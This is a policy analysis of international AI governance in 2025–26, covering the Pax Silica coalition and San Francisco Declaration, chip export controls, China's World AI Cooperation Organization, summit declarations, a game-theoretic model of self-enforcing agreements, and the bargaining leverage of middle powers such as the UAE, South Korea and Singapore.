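They signed it as participants in Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. Singapore joined Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in the non-binding founding declaration, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. The State Department said that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to apply pressure, and that it did not mean to isolate any country.

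Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, has been more direct about its aims. In a talk published by the Hudson Institute, he said the United States must win the AI race and make American-led systems "the global default". He accused opponents of turning supply chains into weapons and using dependency "as a leash".

The coalition grew quickly. India was not in the initial group but signed in February 2026, sooner than Bhandari (2026) had expected in *India Signs the Pax Silica*. The European Union joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Norway and Finland were also members by then, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and three months later they launched their call for control of frontier AI. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24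 countries, the EU and Taiwan as members after the June summit, and reports criticism that the coalition is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since Canada and Mexico are outside it.

Only ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within about a week, according to an A News report that cites Helberg. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the signatories name two kinds of asset to protect.

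- **Sensitive technologies.** These are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and components that AI supply chains need, if a hostile actor who obtained them would gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The design of an advanced chip would qualify.
- **Critical infrastructure.** This covers the physical and digital systems that those supply chains run on, including ports, transport, energy and communications networks, and the platforms that manage them.

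The signatories resolved to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five. Their subjects are security and resilience in AI, cooperation on supply chains, hubs and "safe harbors" to keep those chains secure, the use of AI in important industries, and policies that favour innovation. The Declaration contains no budget, deadline or penalty.

In terms of obligation, this is an ordinary declaration. Its participants "affirm" and "declare" a shared understanding. They tie enforcement to "our respective policies", so India does not have to copy American export rules. The text may still be useful to American officials. If they want Singapore to stop a suspicious shipment, for example, they can quote its promise that protecting these technologies is "a shared endeavor".

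Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" in AI. She did not say whether Xi would raise the matter with Trump, and the leaders met as planned.

### What India, the Emirates, Qatar and Singapore get and accept

The Declaration gives the four countries a seat in the working groups, recognition as trusted partners, and perhaps more favourable treatment from Washington when they apply to buy advanced hardware, but it does not guarantee them a supply of chips. The value of these benefits differs by country. The Emirates would lose the most from a dispute over supply, because of their data-centre project with the United States. India wants cheaper computing power for its developers. Qatar, which is not known for its AI developers, has joined a group with several of the leading chip and software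 producers. Singapore's digital ministry gave general reasons for joining, citing a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

In return, they accept wording that suits Washington. The signatories call for coordinated action on "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", phrases that Western governments often use about China. Singapore and the Emirates do a lot of business with China, so endorsing this wording carries a risk for them.

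They are also subject to American export rules, which apply whether or not a country has signed anything. The United States began with individual buyers, putting the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2022 it restricted China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) recounts. But a Chinese company that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could still rent time on them over the internet, from a data centre in a country where the chips were legal.

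In mid-November 2026, within a day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department issued a rule targeting companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern that access American chips through data centres in third countries. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* describes this rental trade as a "large grey market" and says the rules also target smuggling.

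Host countries bear part of the burden. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Singapore would probably have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, since a local subsidiary's parent company may be based in Shenzhen. It would also lose Chinese customers who had been paying to use its chips. Signing the San Francisco Declaration does not exempt a country from the rule or give it a vote on the next one.

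American officials disagree with Nvidia about whether such controls work. Nvidia said that by the end of its 2026 financial year, the restrictions had effectively shut it out of China's data-centre computing market and helped its competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence, and attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips. Weak demand would also be expected if Nvidia were right, so it does not settle the disagreement. Chinese companies could also have ordered few H200s because renting better chips abroad was easier, in which case the new rule may increase orders.

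### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government can control access to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026, it barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's strongest models, and the order led the company to suspend those models for everyone.

The order applied to allies as well as rivals. Citizens of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore lost access, even though their countries had become founding signatories of Pax Silica six months earlier. Helberg was speaking about America's opponents when he complained of dependency as a leash, but the complaint describes these allies' position fairly well. About two weeks after the order, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at the Pax Silica summit.

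Customers can lose access to a hosted AI model more easily than they can lose the use of chips they already have. After an export ban, an Emirati data centre can run its existing chips for years, though it may be unable to get spare parts or the next generation. A hospital that uses a hosted American model can lose access in a day, a risk it can avoid only by using a downloaded model.

The American government may have had a good reason. Most safety promises in this field concern dangerous capabilities, and a state that can stop a company from serving a dangerous model can impose a restraint that Seoul's signatories only promised to impose on themselves. But the government gave no public reason, so other governments could not tell whether its motive was safety, commerce or politics, and they had good grounds for wanting a second supplier.

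### China's rival offer

China presents itself as that supplier, especially to developing countries. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for cooperation on infrastructure, open-source models, standards and training, and supports the United Nations as the main forum. China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that same month, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026).

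Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan attended in person, according to EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Kazakhstan is also on The National's list of Pax Silica members, but Xinhua does not name India, the Emirates, Qatar or Singapore among WAICO's signatories.

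WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai. This makes it more formal than Pax Silica, which rests on non-binding declarations. In practice the American side has more power, because its partners include countries that make advanced chips or the machines to produce them, and because American export law binds the companies that sell these products. Published accounts of the agreement to establish WAICO cover its principles more than its powers, and mention no budget, voting rules or start date.

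In a speech the day after the signing, Xi announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries, and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Shared equally among the more than 130 members of the Group of 77, the places would come to fewer than 40 per country. Forty trained officials could still help a small ministry a good deal, but they would not make up for its lack of computing power.

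China has much less computing power to share. Huawei showed a large computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at the conference where Xi spoke, but the company's output of AI computing power remains a small fraction of Nvidia's. China's most useful export is probably its open models. A developing country can download one, adapt it to a local language and keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen. Since the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, this has been a real advantage over hosted American services.

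Xi also objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put one country's security above others', evidently referring to American export controls. The argument appeals to states that cannot buy the chips they want, but China has been less open than his speech implies. It has threatened to withhold crucial exports during trade disputes, and a country that relied on Huawei for its data centres would also depend on one foreign supplier.

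### What the two coalitions say about safety

Both coalitions were built mainly for other purposes.

| Text | Supply and access | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica declaration on AI opportunity, June 2026 | Policies that favour growth | A preference for growth over strict regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protection of chips, materials, ports and networks | Misuse of sensitive technologies, as a threat to national and economic security |
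| China's Action Plan, July 2025 | Infrastructure, open models and training | Risk assessment, testing and exchange of information about threats |
| WAICO founding agreement, July 2026 | Cooperation for shared benefit | A general aim that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" |

According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the June signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict rules. Five months later, the San Francisco signatories concentrated on keeping technology from people who would misuse it. This helps safety somewhat, because terrorists who steal a powerful model's weights can remove its safeguards. But a secure supply chain does not make an AI system less dangerous if it escapes its developer's control. The signatories do not mention testing models, reporting incidents or stopping a system that misbehaves, though their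 working group on security and resilience could take up these subjects.

Bessent sees the American lead in AI as a safety measure in itself. He said that any AI-based attack comes from "dangerous" Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The models involved in the summer's break-ins came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which contradicts his first claim. A lead over China may help defend against Chinese hackers, but it does not prevent American laboratories from making their own mistakes, and the pressure to keep the lead may make those mistakes more likely.

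The Chinese texts mention safety more often, but no more precisely. "Safe" is one of three adjectives in WAICO's aims, and its members have not said what would make a model unsafe or who would test it. The Action Plan is somewhat better, since it proposes testing and an exchange of information about threats. Yet the three Chinese companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul had not published them by the end of 2025, and Beijing could ask them to do so without waiting for a new organization.

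Some of the systems used to control chips could later help enforce safety commitments. A government that wants to enforce a limit on training has to know where the chips are and who is using them. The November rule gives data centres a reason to keep such records, and an inspectorate could use them to look for large undeclared training runs. China would be unlikely to accept records that American officials had collected in order to deny it chips, so chip controls and safety inspections would need separate institutions, or at least separate inspectors.

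For now, the most specific work on frontier safety is in the bilateral talks, where the United States and China have discussed incident warnings and testing methods. Sharing methods is easier than sharing results, because a laboratory can explain how it tests for deception without revealing how its model performed. Sharing methods would also help each country judge the other's safety claims. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. By then, their officials could at least agree on what counts as an incident and who should receive the warnings.

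## What gives new entrants bargaining power

New entrant states have hosted summits, helped draft texts and, in September 2026, launched a call of their own. They have done best where they had something the leading powers or their companies wanted. But the leading developers are still American and Chinese, so no group of other states can decide by itself how safely companies build frontier AI.

### More seats and weaker terms

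| Case and date | Host or initiator | Signatories | Refused or did not sign | Form of text | Strongest safety duty | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | China stayed out of the testing statement | Declaration, plus a statement by 10 countries, the EU and companies | Governments plan to test frontier models | International AI Safety Report |
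| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | China, Brazil | Declarations and company commitments | Companies hold back models whose risks exceed their thresholds | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks |
| AI convention, September 2024 | Council of Europe | 20 states and the EU | Six of 11 non-member negotiators | Treaty | Testing before first use, "where appropriate" | One ratification; not in force |
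| Paris, February 2025 | France and India | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Declaration | None on severe risk | Current AI foundation |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 89 countries and two organizations | Nigeria, South Africa | Declaration and company commitments | None on severe risk | Geneva summit, June 2027 |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025–26 | General Assembly | Consensus in 2025; a vote of 117 to 2 on the panel's members | United States and Paraguay voted against the members | Resolution and co-chairs' summary | None | Second Dialogue, May 2027 |
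| Call for control, September 2026 | Norway and Finland | 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, India, South Korea | Leaders' call | A demand that companies test models before release | Meeting of 31 countries in October |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | France | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Joint declaration | Developers build shutdown mechanisms | No framework or repository by early December |
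| US–China agreement, September 2026 | United States and China | Two governments | None | White House fact sheet | A channel for reporting incidents | Channel not working by mid-November |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China | 29 countries | None known | Founding agreement | A general aim of "safe" AI | No known start date |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | United States | 10 countries | Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands planned to sign later | Declaration | None on testing models | Five proposed working groups |

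The summit series seems to confirm the common complaint that safety terms get weaker as more countries take part. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsing countries from outside the EU rose from 22 to 62, and the warning of catastrophic harm disappeared. Of the two texts from autumn 2026 that deal most directly with frontier models, one has the support of only 20 countries and the other of only nine.

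A small group does not guarantee strong terms. The ten governments in San Francisco did not mention model testing. The United States and China agreed on a channel that was still not working two months later. In Seoul, the ministers of 27 countries described severe risks more bluntly than the leaders of ten countries had the day before.

The host's aims predict the terms better than the number of countries does. Britain wanted to discuss misuse and loss of control, whereas India wanted to discuss access. The governments that joined the New Delhi declaration after the summit cannot have weakened it, because officials had already settled the text. More likely, the weak text attracted them. However, a host that wants many signatories may write a weak draft to attract them, and the growth in numbers also coincided with the change of American president in 2025. With so few cases, nobody can separate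 the effect of adding countries from these other influences.

The claim that states without leading AI developers now press hardest for controls fits Norway, Finland and Eswatini well, but not India or Cambodia. Eswatini's prime minister, for example, asked the UN for rules that others can audit. The claim also describes diplomacy better than law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by its definition, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires a developer to have its models evaluated.

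The prohibitions in the sample cover how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities usually have to wait until someone causes harm before they can act. Kenya, which signed the September call, is drafting some of the sample's strictest duties for AI providers, but the draft is not legally binding.

### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

In the 1990s the economist Scott Barrett developed a model to explain why environmental treaties often attract few members or achieve little. No world government can enforce a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if it is what Barrett called self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

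In an example with ten equal states, each can act, which for AI might mean holding its developers to strict safety rules. A state that acts loses 4.5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that acts alone ends up with 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. If *k* states act, each of them gets *k* − 4.5 and each of the others gets *k*.

| States that act | Result for each of them | Result for each outsider | Total for all ten |
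|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – | 55 |

Five states are the smallest group that gains by acting. If one of the five left, the other four would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. All five therefore stay. An outsider gets 5 and would get only 1.5 as the sixth member, so it does not join. The agreement therefore includes only half the states and produces half the possible gain.

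The size of the group depends on the cost of acting. If acting cost 0.5, every state would gain by acting alone, and nobody would need a treaty. Endorsing the New Delhi declaration was a little like this, because it required so little that a government hardly had to care who else endorsed it. If acting cost 9.5, states would gain only if all ten acted, and then by just 0.5 each. Barrett concluded that large agreements tend to last only when cooperation achieves little more than states would achieve separately.

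Two states hold most of the capability in frontier AI, so the assumption of equal states does not fit. Suppose that acting costs a state 4.5, and that action by either leader gives every state a benefit of 4, while action by any of the other eight gives every state only 0.25. If all ten act, each still receives 10 before costs, as in Barrett's case. If only the eight act, each receives 2, less than half its cost. If only the two leaders act, every state receives 8, and each leader keeps 3.5 after costs. Neither leader wants to leave, because the other would then receive only 4, less than its cost, and would stop acting. An agreement between the two leaders therefore achieves four times as much as one among the other eight, and the benefit depends more on which states join than on how many do.

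*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make the United States and China the initial members of its governing council. The council could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Most new entrants would be bound by the agreement without having a seat on the council.

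The other eight states may still have bargaining power, depending on what they can offer or withhold. Suppose each leader expects to lose 9 from restraint, perhaps in military or commercial advantages. Acting together would now leave each leader with 8 − 9 = −1, so neither acts. The other states would each gain 8 from the leaders' restraint, so they could offer the two leaders something worth slightly more than 2 in total, or about 0.25 per state, in return for it. They could also threaten to withhold something of similar value. Each of the eight would prefer the rest to contribute, so they face a smaller version of Barrett's problem.

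### Five sources of leverage

Hosting let India organise a declaration around its own themes, but a host's influence fades quickly after the summit. Velasco and colleagues add that the early hosts had expertise in advanced AI that later ones may lack. A host without that expertise would depend more on companies and other governments to write a technical text.

A government with a domestic AI developer can offer that company's signature along with its own, as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea could in Seoul. But the company's signature is worth less if the company is far from the frontier. According to Schwab and colleagues, even Mistral and Cohere fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations that California uses to define a frontier model.

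Energy and capital for data centres are valuable because developers want to build faster than many electricity grids allow. The United Arab Emirates has offered money for data centres in France and a site for them in Abu Dhabi. But an investor has the most leverage before construction. Afterwards, it owns buildings and power lines that are worth much less without chips, and another government controls the export of those chips.

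The European Union has the most leverage from market access, but Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much rules such as its AI Act change models elsewhere. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe, so documentation rules may have no effect abroad. Safety measures that apply to the model itself are more likely to have an effect abroad, because building a separate model for each market would be expensive.

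Votes matter most in the UN General Assembly, where the countries of the Group of 77 form a majority. The Assembly appointed the scientific panel over American opposition, but its votes cannot force laboratories to admit inspectors.

### The United Arab Emirates in every forum

The Emirates has used most of these sources of leverage, and it has signed more of the texts than most countries have.

| Forum | What the country or its companies signed | What it gained |
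|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | The declaration, but not the testing statement | A place among the first 28 countries |
| Seoul, 2024 | The ministers' statement; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute made the company commitments | Two companies on a list with Google and OpenAI |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Nothing, as it took no part in the talks | Nothing |
| Paris, February 2025 | The summit statement | A planned data-centre campus in France, which it will help pay for |
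| New Delhi, February 2026 | The declaration | Continuity as a participant before it hosts in 2028 |
| UN Dialogue, July 2026 | Nothing, as governments had no text to sign | An audience for its investments in Africa and South America |
| Call for control, September 2026 | The call, through its foreign minister | A claim to a voice in any later rules |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nothing, according to the latest list | Nothing |
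| Pax Silica, 2026 | Membership and the San Francisco Declaration | Seats in working groups and recognition as a trusted partner |

According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the United States and the Emirates announced the Abu Dhabi campus during Donald Trump's visit in 2025, before the Emirates joined the American coalition, Pax Silica, in early 2026. The dates therefore do not support the idea that the campus was a reward for joining. Membership may instead protect the supply of chips that the campus needs. In April 2026, the two governments also held the first meeting of a joint working group on AI.

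The Emirates had already invested in the supply chain. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that ADQ, an Abu Dhabi investment company, contributed $600 million to a $1.8 billion critical minerals consortium in October 2025, alongside the US government's development finance agency. The newspaper argues that Emirati port operators also became more valuable to the coalition when the San Francisco signatories counted ports as critical infrastructure. This is Emirati press opinion, but it identifies something most AI developers cannot provide.

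Membership also brings practical contacts. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, discussed the security of AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company. Governments at the retreat also considered what the coalition's five proposed working groups could deliver within six months. Members can influence those plans before other countries see them.

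The Emirates has not always followed Washington. It signed the September call without the United States, and in November it joined dozens of countries in France in signing the Children First Declaration. According to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*, President Emmanuel Macron said that under the agreement, no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation. "Authorisation" suggests that some authority could refuse to approve a system, which would be stricter than anything else the Emirates has signed. But the participants gave themselves until 2045 to achieve concrete results.

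The Emirates has given up little under this strategy so far, because none of the summit texts limits its data centres or requires it to pass a law. The clearest gap is in domestic follow-through. Its state-backed Technology Innovation Institute promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and unless it has done so by 2028, the Emirates will be in a weak position to ask other countries' companies for stronger commitments that year.

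### How South Korea and Singapore keep their options open

South Korea's main source of leverage is its production of memory chips, which AI systems need in large quantities. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites estimates that the country makes over 60% of the world's memory chips and sold more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. South Korea also depends on the United States for its defence. Tran describes its strategy as delay and hedging, since siding completely with either power would be damaging.

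South Korea's chips give Washington a reason not to punish the country, but they do not give Seoul a say over American rules. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, Seoul negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories without a separate licence for each shipment. The waivers gave the companies time to decide where to invest. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them, and the companies had no comparable replacement for the equipment.

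South Korea's record on safety texts is consistent with this caution. It co-hosted the Seoul summit and helped found Pax Silica, but it signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration, and the United States stayed out of both. It did sign the Paris statement without the United States in February 2025, so it does not always avoid such texts. In 2027 it will co-chair the UN Dialogue, which will let it organise the discussion without taking sides.

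Singapore has signed more of the safety texts. It backed the Bletchley testing statement, helped found the institute network, co-chaired the science group for New Delhi and signed the September call. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore signed the call because AI risks cross borders and countries therefore need to cooperate on safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Singapore is also in Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration.

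Tran calls this selective alignment, in which a country works with different partners on different subjects. Singapore can do this more easily than South Korea because its strengths are in standards, data centres and cybersecurity, and it can change a partnership on testing faster than a company can move a chip factory. Tran also thinks countries like Singapore could become intermediaries. If the United States and China cannot check each other's AI systems, they might trust an audit or certificate from a competent third country.

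The role of auditor is attractive for a small state, but it requires access from both powers, and neither has offered it. Beijing may also doubt the neutrality of a country that belongs to an American-led coalition. For now, Singapore's work on joint testing methods is more useful than any certificate it could issue, because other governments can use those methods without having to trust Singapore. Tran does not claim that either government planned its strategy, and a series of separate decisions could have produced the same pattern.

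### Proposals for middle-power coalitions

Some researchers want middle powers to build a frontier model together. Yoshua Bengio and researchers in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden wrote a blueprint for pooling computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum's summary (2025). In an interview published by Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated that the project would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. Private investors spend nearly that much on AI infrastructure in one year, according to the figure Guterres gave in Geneva. By contrast, Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reported that Canada's government recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere.

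A shared model would avoid part of Barrett's problem because the members could refuse access to countries that had not paid, whereas nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a rival's restraint. However, the members would have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could stop a release, and they would be adding another competitor to a race that many of them consider dangerous. The project would help safety mainly if its members held their own model to rules that the leading companies could copy.

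Leicht considers such an expensive project because countries without frontier AI are the most exposed to its disruption. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that these countries should worry more than the employees of AI companies, who own shares in the technology and can easily find other work. Leicht's *a roadmap for ai middle powers* adds that trade alone may not secure access to frontier AI. If governments come to treat the best models as weapons, a country might need near-frontier AI to defend itself but find no one willing to sell it.

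Another option is to bargain for access to a model instead of building one. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Chatham House recommends that countries identify one or two specialist strengths in the supply chain, protect them from foreign takeovers, and exchange them for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is an obvious candidate for the Netherlands. Most countries have no obvious candidate, and for many of them Chatham House considers deliberate alignment with the United States or China the most coherent choice. Alignment gives a country a supplier, but the country can no longer bargain by threatening to leave.

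A coalition to set rules would cost less than one to build AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for like-minded countries to do both together, according to Chatham House. Suppose each of 20 countries is worth 1 to a developer, and meeting a safety requirement costs the developer 10, however many countries impose it. If one country imposed the requirement alone, the developer would leave. If all 20 did, the developer would comply, because it would earn 20 by doing so. Since even 11 countries would be enough, one country might be tempted to drop the requirement in exchange for early access to a new model and hope the others held firm.

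Leicht doubts that regulation of this kind can restrain the leading developers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, enforcement against frontier companies is politically fragile, and no international text can bind an American government that considers control over AI development a strategic necessity. He concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. This advice makes sense for a country acting alone but is weaker for a large group, and rules on use apply too late to prevent an accident that happens while a company is testing its model.

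Britain and Singapore lost access when Anthropic's models were suspended in June 2026, although neither had a law on frontier developers. The suspension makes it easy to imagine countries losing access for making demands, which is the other common reply, but it also undermines the argument for staying quiet. A country needs an alternative to American models whether or not it regulates.

Schwab and colleagues report an earlier Chatham House argument that serious coordination would become feasible only after an AI crisis had crossed borders, and only where states could build on existing institutions. The September call fits this prediction quite well, since it followed the summer's break-ins and asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms. It is less clear whether those incidents were severe enough to sustain cooperation.

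Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. For example, almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample has the power to act on its findings. A parliament could give its own institute that power without waiting for the United States or China. It could also require companies that sell models in its country to report serious incidents. If several parliaments adopted the same reporting rule, developers would face the same requirement in many markets, even without a signed international agreement.
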